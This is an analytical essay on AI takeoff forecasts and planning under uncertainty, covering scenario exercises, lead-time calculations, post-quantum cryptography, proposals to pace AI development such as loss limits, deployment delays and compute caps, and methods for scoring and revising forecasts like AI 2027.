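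Halving Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff multipliers delays superintelligence by only 13 months, because the original takeoff is so short. Superintelligence would still arrive within about two years of the superhuman coder. For Felix's ten-year takeoff, the multipliers would have to be about nine times too high. But dividing the first one, 5, by nine gives a number below 1, which would mean that AI slows research down. Felix therefore has to argue that the later multipliers are far too high, or that the remaining research would take humans many more years than the supplement assumes.

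An early sign is evidence for a steep timeline only if slower forecasts don't also predict it. Better coding agents in 2026 fit almost any forecast, so their arrival would be little evidence for *AI 2027*. A rise in the AI R&D multiplier from 5 to 25 within a few months would be much stronger evidence, but by then superintelligence would be about four months away on the scenario's schedule.

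## Planning when the speed is uncertain

Waiting for the strongest evidence of a fast takeoff could leave a planner only months to act, but a planner who treats a fast takeoff as certain could use up every resource preparing for a crisis that comes ten years later or not at all. Governments have the same problem with wars and pandemics, and they usually deal with it by writing several scenarios and asking which preparations would help in more than one.

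### Fast and slow paths side by side

The UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030 around the time of Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. In "Advanced AI on a knife edge", a large company releases a system that it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. In "AI Disappoints", progress falls short of expectations. In the OECD's 2026 scenarios for 2030, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Neither set includes probabilities, and in both, the fast case is one plausible future among several.

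In RAND's *Infinite Potential* AGI exercises, players act as senior American officials who have to respond to an emergency involving very advanced AI. The exercises don't require an estimate of how likely the emergency is, because their purpose is to find out what officials would lack if it happened.

Leaving out probabilities keeps officials from arguing about numbers but makes it hard to decide how much to spend on each scenario. Someone who reads five scenarios may end up treating each as 20% likely.

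In their April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues don't endorse any forecast or scenario either. They want agencies to have response options for a short timeline, but admit that if AGI arrives within one to four years, events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend. Their slow case is less detailed than the British one. They largely assume that investment and progress will continue, and don't develop a scenario in which AI stagnates.

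The review is more specific about timing. It recommends that safety and security measures follow what AI can do, that workforce policy follow observed effects on jobs, and that investment in innovation continue whatever the timeline. It also recommends *triggers*, observable events that make an agency reconsider its assumptions. Examples include AI completing multiweek software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

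These triggers are much closer than they probably looked in April. By August, AI was already completing 26% of research and development tasks at Anthropic under supervision. If "multiweek" means 80 hours of human work, METR's fast trend reaches it in about January 2027 at a 50% success rate, but not until around the start of 2028 at 80%. An agency that adopts this trigger without choosing a success rate could spend a year arguing about whether it has been met. Yearly reviews would also be too slow. Sarma and colleagues note that four leading companies released major models within 25 days in late 2025.

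### Why lead time matters more than the median

Suppose preparing for a threshold takes a ministry 24 months and costs 10, and being unprepared when AI crosses it costs 100. Being ready for a given 24-month period is worth the money if the chance of a crossing in that period is above 10%, because 10% of 100 is 10. But the ministry has to start preparing 24 months before the period begins, so if it waits until the chance for the *next* 24 months passes 10%, it will finish just as those months run out.

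Suppose this ministry is deciding in January 2027, using the invented timeline for the Automated Coder, which has its median in 2030. It will be ready in January 2029 if it starts now, or in January 2031 if it waits two years. The choice makes a difference if the threshold falls in 2029 or 2030, which has a 25% chance, so starting now saves 25 on average for a cost of 10. A forecaster with a median of 2045 who gave those two years a 12% chance would also recommend starting now, so the ministry doesn't need to know which forecaster is right.

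Changing the lead time does affect the decision. The table compares starting in January 2027 with starting two years later.

| Preparation takes | Chance the threshold comes before it is ready | Chance it comes in the two years after that | Average saving | Saving if preparation prevents only half the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5% | 32.5% | 32.5 | 16 |
| 24 months | 30% | 25% | 25 | 12.5 |
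| 48 months | 55% | 12% | 12 | 6 |

The four-year project will probably finish too late, so it is barely worth its cost of 10, and not worth it if it prevents only half the damage. A ministry in that position should look for a smaller version that takes six months or a way to delay the threshold.

The break-even chance is 10% divided by the share of the damage that preparation prevents, so it rises to 20% if preparation prevents half the damage and to 40% if it prevents a quarter.

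The calculation so far assumes that unfinished preparation is useless. If protection instead builds steadily over the 24 months, starting now also saves 17.5 on average in 2027 and 2028, when the ministry would otherwise have no protection. This is a good reason to begin with the parts that help on their own.

A ministry that waits will often have to pay the 10 later anyway, so starting now adds less than 10 to its expected spending. But waiting lets the ministry learn what to prepare for, and some of what it buys in 2027 will be out of date by 2029. The risk of purchases going out of date matters most for equipment built around a particular AI system, and much less for basics such as trained staff and backups.

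### The switch to post-quantum cryptography

Cryptographers have spent years planning for a threat whose date is uncertain. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Nobody knows when such a computer will exist, but an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once it does. *Post-quantum cryptography* uses different problems, which researchers expect to be hard even for quantum computers.

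The cryptographer Michele Mosca turned this into a simple test. An organisation is in trouble if

x + y > z

where x is how long its data must stay secret, y is how long it needs to switch to new cryptography, and z is how long it will be before attackers can break the old kind. Suppose that a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, the switch takes 5, and attackers will be able to break the old cryptography in 12. The sum is 15, which is 3 too many. Anything the hospital sends in the last three years before it finishes the switch will become readable while it still has to be secret. The hospital therefore has to finish within two years, even though the threat is twelve years away.

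People had mostly treated z as a question about quantum hardware. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards institute. Both companies moved their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

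In Mosca's terms, they cut y to about half a year because z had become less certain. They couldn't change x. If data must stay secret for 10 years and attackers are less than 10 years away, even an instant switch fails, because switching doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. Outsiders can't work out z because the companies have withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, but they can still reduce y. According to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, had already backed the US government's call to switch as soon as possible.

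Neither company needed to predict this discovery, because NIST had already published the standards for dealing with quantum computers, and they happened to work against a threat from AI as well. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that plans for harder scenarios often produce tools that are useful in easier ones. But the outcome also depended partly on luck. If AI had found a flaw in the new standards instead, organisations that had switched early would have had to switch again. And a utility can't simply choose to shorten y to six months if it has old equipment that the manufacturer no longer updates.

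### Limits tied to measurements

A plan can also depend on measurements of AI systems rather than on a date. Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses partly to argue for such a plan. AI companies would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. The plan would not require a forecast, because each limit would apply whenever the companies reached it, however fast progress was.

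Somebody still has to choose the limit. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. Nobody could have predicted from the loss curve that this ability would appear at that point. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that loss is detached from the tests people use to make decisions.

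According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan replied that the data was valuable but that using loss as a limit had three drawbacks. First, loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Second, a company can change its loss by adjusting the training mix or the format of the test. Third, a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

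OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3 illustrate the first drawback. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index. o3 had a worse loss, about 0.902, but scored 149. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add an example of gaming in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contains one. An auditor would spot this immediately, but subtler tricks would be harder to catch. They also worry about an *overhang*, a stock of better algorithms that companies discover but can't use under the limit. If the limit ends, or someone steals the algorithms, progress could jump most of the way back to its old trend. And they think it plausible that further training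 could already turn one of today's pretrained models into a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), in which case the limit would come too late.

Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because companies could amend a weak standard and an overhang is harmful only if the later burst outweighs the time gained. They are right that a flawed limit can be better than none. They are also less worried than Kaplan about comparing loss across companies. Each company now measures loss on its own code, but a third party could give them all the same text to measure it on.

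Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how companies divide their computing power. Using more measures makes a limit harder to game, but it also gives a company more room to argue about which one counts, unless the agreement settles that in advance.

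Any of these limits can fail if a model crosses it before anyone has measured the model. Anthropic's announcement that it had met its own acceleration threshold may have come almost four months late. At 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon slightly more than doubles during a delay that long. A planner who fears models with a 100-hour horizon and expects a similar delay should set the limit a little below 50 hours.

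A company can also keep a new model out of use until safety tests are done. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a company register each version with an auditor, then use it only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. The period might have to grow because some problems are hard to find in a short test, such as those that appear when many agents work together or over long tasks. The developer may continue training the model during testing, so the tested version can be weaker than the latest one when the results come in.

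### What a six-week delay buys

In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security for the model's weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

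A day later, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reported that the AI Futures Project's modelling gave a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks that is slightly too low.

The estimate is so small because Anthropic didn't stop the smaller experiments through which researchers find most of the methods used in pretraining. By January the company should have better methods than it had in November, so the delayed model should be better than one started in November. But Anthropic goes without the new model's help with research for about six weeks. If that help would have made research 6% faster, its absence sets research back by about two and a half days. This is only a rough check on Lifland's figure, and the delay would be about two weeks if the new model would have made research 50% faster.

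Amodei and Lifland can therefore both be right. Six weeks is a long time for a company whose rivals are a few months behind, and its security team can use all six weeks before there is a new model to steal. But a government that needs six more weeks before AI becomes dangerous gets only two or three days. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might use the chips for post-training in the meantime, as part of its normal cycle. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement.

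Measures that slow the research itself allow more time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes speed limits on AI that improves AI, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) simulates these waits with the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes a cap on the share of computing power that companies use for capabilities research.

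| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks to SAR, 4 weeks to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), 37 days to superintelligence |
| Wait 60 days | 126 days to superintelligence |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | 2 months to SAR, 3.5 to 5 months to TED-AI |
| Cap capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

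A waiting period that applies to every new model can delay superintelligence by more than the length of the period. Each model starts helping researchers late, which delays the next model further. But Gould and Bostock find the effect disappointing, because researchers can keep using the last approved model, which is only slightly worse.

These estimates agree partly because they come from the same group or from its model. The AI Futures Project also favours much stronger measures than Amodei does, so it has some reason to find that weak ones achieve little. The order of the rows is probably more reliable than the number of days, because the order depends on whether each measure lets the research continue.

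### Two ways for a plan to fail

Mowshowitz rejects any plan that depends on having more time than there may be. A regulator who needs four years to approve AI for power grids makes this mistake, as does a legislature that intends to wait for next year's assessment. Mowshowitz hasn't seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it arrived in 2027. Working faster helps only up to a point, so some plans also have to include a way to slow AI down.

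He also rejects plans that depend on the crucial events happening in 2027 and have no fallback if they happen later. On the invented timeline, there is a 90% chance that the Automated Coder does not arrive that year. A ministry that had spent its whole budget on 2027 would then enter 2028 with no money, tired staff and a public less willing to listen to a second warning. This error becomes very harmful if the threshold arrives in 2029 and nobody is still preparing. People who think a fast takeoff is very likely tend to dismiss it as the less harmful error, which may be true within a single year.

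Lifland would prefer that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, such as the one in *AI 2040*. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. This plan allows for the talks failing, but a long pause would still have serious drawbacks if the danger turned out to be decades away. Amodei opposes stopping altogether, because AI has benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. Lifland answers that making the risk from AI very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough.

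A planner can avoid both errors without settling that argument. Suppose the ministry has a budget of 10. It might spend 4 in early 2027 on measures that work within six months, such as faster patching and offline backups. It could put 3 into slower projects that it can cancel, and hold 3 until a trigger fires. If AI crosses the threshold in late 2027, the ministry has at least its quickest protections in place. If the year passes uneventfully, the backups still protect against ordinary criminals, the slower projects are well under way, and the ministry has 3 left for whatever it needs in 2028.

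## Scoring and revising forecasts

A ministry that withholds money until a set condition is met still has to decide whose forecasts to believe in the meantime. Nobody can score a prediction of superintelligence in 2028 until that year is over, which is too late for anyone who had to act on it. Forecasters can test their forecasts earlier by also predicting intermediate results, such as benchmark scores or a company's revenue, and scoring those predictions as they fall due.

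### Scores that arrive early

A timeline already contains some early predictions. The invented timeline for the Automated Coder gives it a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, and so a 90% chance of not arriving that year. The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is better. If 2027 passes without an Automated Coder, the forecaster who made that timeline scores 0.11, while a rival who gave 2027 a 60% chance scores 0.92.

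The forecaster then has to rescale the remaining probabilities, so the 20% for 2028 becomes 20/90, or 22%. If the Automated Coder arrives in 2028, that year scores 1.50. The scores for the two years add up to 1.61, the same as the original 20% would have scored if everyone had waited until 2028 to score it, so scoring year by year gives feedback sooner without changing the total.

The Brier score, the squared error that ForecastBench uses, is gentler on confident mistakes:

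| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 4% | 0.92 | 3.22 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 6.91 |

The bottom rows matter for fast takeoff, where people argue about whether a chance is 4% or 0.1%. If the event happens, the Brier score is nearly the same for both forecasts, but the logarithmic score is more than twice as large for 0.1% as for 4%. Under both rules, forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes 70% can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by saying 70% and a worse score of 0.30 by exaggerating to 100%.

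A score means little on its own, because some questions are easy. The usual comparison is with a simple trend. If a straight line does as well as the expert, the expert's reasoning did not improve the forecast. METR's January 2026 data gave three different doubling times, depending on whether the trend started in 2019, 2023 or 2024. Extending Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour time horizon at these rates from its release to the end of 2026 gives about 20, 40 or 110 hours. Almost any forecast beats one of these, so somebody has to choose the trend before the results come in.

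### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* contains enough numbers for its writers to score it while the story is still running. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, turned each prediction into a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. Here are some of the results:

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
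|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion for the leading company | June | By October |
| Lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

They put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026 and raised it to about 75% in July. At 65%, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if growth in chips and staff slows as they expect.

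The overall figure depends on the weighting. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead, because they are less sure about what a given amount of computing power will achieve than about how much there will be. This made their own scenario look worse, but it seems the better choice.

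An error in the original scenario also affects the result for time horizons, because the curve the team published wasn't a real run of the 2025 model. METR's 80% horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

The worst result was for AI's contribution to research. Second Thoughts objected that this uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres. One of the scenario's writers replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but it is indirect evidence about research. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that it had published *AI 2027* before METR released its trial in which AI slowed developers down. The team later lowered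 its estimate of the uplift at the start of the story, so by the end of 2025 the actual uplift had only reached the scenario's starting level.

In November 2026 the same quantity appeared to be about five months ahead of schedule. METR's findings at Anthropic implied that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, the team reproduced the scenario's rough course in a model, which reached 1.7 only around April 2027. The two gradings do not show that AI's contribution went from 17% of the prediction to more than 100% in nine months, because they used different evidence and the earlier one relied on guesses about uplift that the team itself considered poor.

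Other measures still suggest the opposite. Naam calculates that the 80% time horizons in the original scenario are 111 times longer than those in OpenAI's internal data and 114 times longer than Google's. If reality is ahead of the scenario on research speed but far behind it on everyday tasks, the difference can't be described as a single pace.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project's November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Scorers usually cancel a conditional forecast if its condition fails, so they need a definition of "substantial". The group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining sets AI progress back by only days, while a 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research would set it back by a year. A setback of days presumably doesn't cancel the forecast and a setback of a year does, but a two-month setback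 could be judged either way.

A forecaster could instead extend the deadline by the estimated delay. This keeps the forecast open, but someone with no stake in the score should estimate the delay.

Cancelling also biases the scores, because governments and companies are more likely to slow down if AI is advancing alarmingly fast. Suppose there are 100 possible versions of 2027, and in 60 of them a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive by December if nobody intervened. Governments or companies slow down in 30 of those 60, but in only 2 of the other 40. That leaves 68 versions without a slowdown, and the SAR arrives in 30 of them, or 44%. A forecaster who said 60% was right about the chance of a SAR without intervention, but will look overconfident on the cases that are scored.

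"What will happen if nobody slows down?" is therefore a different question from "What would happen if nobody were going to slow down?" Until August 2026, the group hadn't settled which kind of forecast it was making. Its supplementary notes implied that it allowed for slowdowns, but some of its members assumed there wouldn't be any. Its forecasts now address the second question, because they assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

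### Nineteen months of revisions

The AI Futures Project has revised its views in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* has a superhuman coder in March 2027; the team's own medians are mostly later | – |
| December 2025 | Full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than in the previous model | A better model of how AI helps research before it does all the coding |
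| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods gave similar dates |
| November 2026 | SAR probably in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

These rows cover three different thresholds, so they don't form a single series. Because a SAR is a harder target than an Automated Coder, November's move is larger than it looks. In August even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave only a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029.

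The AI Futures Project reported that improvements to its model contributed more to its December revision than new evidence did. Kokotajlo had a strong feeling that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, but he thought the feeling was probably wrong and mostly followed the model. So far his feeling looks more accurate than the model, though one success is a weak reason to prefer it next time.

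In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) revised its forecasts using new outside evidence, switching to METR's revised tasks and adding three new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Opus 4.6, he also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one. If the horizon grew at a steady exponential rate from Opus 4.6's 63 minutes, the shorter doubling time would cut the wait from about 69 months to 50, and the lower requirement would cut it by another 6. His actual date is earlier because his model also includes faster-than-exponential growth and AI's help with research. Most of the shift therefore came from a measured trend, and a smaller part from his impression of one model.

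By August the group had found a method that takes the *coding uplift* (how many times faster engineers work with AI), subtracts 1, and assumes the result grows exponentially. This method doesn't require guessing what time horizon an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to about 20. After subtracting 1 from each, the growth is from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

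Extrapolations from time horizons and revenue gave him nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident, but he had to change his mind less than three months later. Although the three methods used different data, he had guessed the inputs to all of them. The group acknowledged that it might have chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views.

### November's methods side by side

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the SAR:

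| Method | Median or central date | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 | METR's assessment |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent, faster pace of AI progress |
| Extending how much uplift each extra point of capability brings | July or December 2027 | Capability scores, the acceleration and staff reports |
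| Extending the share of tasks that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 | Anthropic's records |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027, if there is a software-only singularity | Assumptions about the feedback loop |
| Extending self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff reports |

The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because, in the runs that pass its filter, AI's research taste had typically reached the level of a median human researcher by September 2026. It also allows AI to speed up research further before that date, which the straight-line method doesn't. The date moves later if the group also requires the acceleration to have been 1.2-fold in May, because most runs that reach 1.7-fold by November are growing faster than a rise from 1.2-fold to 1.7-fold over those months.

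Five of the six methods point to 2027, but they are not independent. Several depend directly on the acceleration that METR measured, and most of the rest use figures from the same company. If Anthropic was only catching up with its rivals, the first three dates are all too early. The two methods that depend least on METR's estimate, the share of tasks and the staff reports, give some of the latest dates. But staff probably exaggerate how much AI helps them, and neither method accounts for automation speeding up progress.

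As 凤凰网 reports, a public graph supports the 1.9-fold rise in the growth of Anthropic's scores, but there is much less public evidence that AI caused about 80% of that rise, and the 1.7 figure depends on that share.

The forecasters also talk to one another. Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her reading of METR's report. Davidson, whose toy model appears in the table, moved strongly towards shorter timelines because of the same report. Comments from other forecasters catch mistakes, but they also make later agreement among the forecasters less informative.

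### How far one surprise should move a forecast

Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. A forecaster who sees a result that unlikely should trust the model less, and can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much less.

Suppose a forecaster starts with 80% of the weight on the existing model, which gave the acceleration 4%, and 20% on a faster model, which gave it 30%. The weight on the faster model after the surprise is

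(0.2 × 0.30) / (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.04) ≈ 0.65

The faster model rises from 20% to about 65%, because it made the result 7.5 times as likely.

This treats the acceleration as a fact, whereas the forecaster has only seen an estimate of it. Suppose METR would report an acceleration this large 80% of the time if it were real, and would sometimes report one by mistake if it weren't. The weight on the faster model then depends heavily on how often mistakes happen:

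| Chance of a mistaken report | Weight on the faster model |
|---|---|
| 0% | 65% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 20% | 30% |

A 10% chance of a mistake removes more than half of the update because the acceleration was so unlikely beforehand, at about 9% across the two models. Even a fairly reliable report of it is therefore slightly more likely to be mistaken than true. METR thought an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 would be unsurprising, so a forecaster can't reasonably set the chance of a mistake at zero.

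The effect on dates is large too. If a SAR in 2027 has a 10% chance under the old model and an 80% chance under the faster one, the combined forecast starts at 24%. It rises to 56% if the forecaster accepts the estimate completely, but only to 36% if the forecaster allows a 10% chance of a mistake. (A fuller calculation would also update the forecasts within each model.) Two forecasters who began with the same models and read the same report can therefore disagree about whether a SAR in 2027 is likely.

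The calculation is meaningful only if the forecaster wrote down the 20% and the 30% before seeing the result. Otherwise, the forecaster can easily invent a model that predicts faster progress and say it would have given 30%, and no allowance for mistakes can correct for that.

### Too far, or too late?

Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, then decided that people, himself included, had moved too fast. Doubling Anthropic's computing power for experiments relative to its usual trend would alone have made overall progress 1.24 times as fast. An AI that really made each researcher seven times faster would be so valuable that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing the AI, and Tadepalli doubts that the researchers would agree.

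OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to have the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median respondent would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3. GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the uplift compared with having no AI must be higher. Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind, whose latest models have caught up on benchmarks even though its data on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. Catching up should have been harder if AI help were already decisive.

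Mowshowitz worries that some people are overreacting, but he thinks many of the updates correct an earlier failure to listen, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. He thinks people should have done much of this updating before METR reported anything.

Cotra's review of her January forecast, published on 5 March 2026, supports the second complaint. She had forecast a 24-hour time horizon by December. By March, Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 METR software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Cotra then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December if anyone could still measure it. Her original median was close to the trend since 2019, and her new guess was close to the trend since 2024.

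Cotra also thought that very long projects might be easier for AI than their length suggests, since a manager can split a month's work into smaller pieces but can't do the same with an hour's work. She kept her estimate of a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026. Other forecasters had told her the estimate seemed a bit high, but she no longer saw any solid trend that ruled out full automation by then.

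Cotra had underestimated the speed of AI progress before. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error in her 2020 forecast to algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% she had assumed. Todd, who argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, also found that his projections for the end of 2026 had been too slow. Repeated errors in one direction, unlike a single miss, suggest a bias that forecasters could have corrected sooner.

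The August update shows why they didn't. Anthropic's surveys had already found coding uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. After adjusting for an unusually strong model, the group got a doubling time of 3.5 months. Extrapolating at that rate from an uplift of 4 in April gives an Automated Coder in early 2027, more than a year before Kokotajlo's estimate. He used a lower uplift partly because a METR study had found only 1.04 to 1.2, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research as a whole. He used slower growth partly because researchers he respected thought it was slower. This caution was sensible, but it probably made his forecast too late.

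Forecasts for coding and AI research have repeatedly underestimated progress for years, so the stronger criticism there is that forecasters revise too late. For Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the stronger criticism is that they overreact to new evidence. Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, mainly because of a report that covers only AI research at one company.

A forecaster's revisions can show whether they habitually overreact. If their probabilities are sound, the squares of all the changes to a forecast, including the last jump to 0 or 1, add up on average to p(1 − p), where p is the first probability. For a forecast that starts at 30%, that is 0.21. If someone goes from 30% to 60%, back to 30% and up to 60% again, the squares already total 0.27 before the question resolves. One such case doesn't prove overreaction, but a forecaster who does this on question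 after question is responding to noise.

The filtered model will be tested first, because it gives even odds of a SAR by the end of February 2027. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to this model and the extrapolation of staff reports, and thinks the extrapolation implies only a 5% chance by then. If February ends without a SAR, the weight on the filtered model should fall from 50% to about 34%. If one arrives in mid-March instead, the forecaster will have to decide whether Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research counts as a slowdown.
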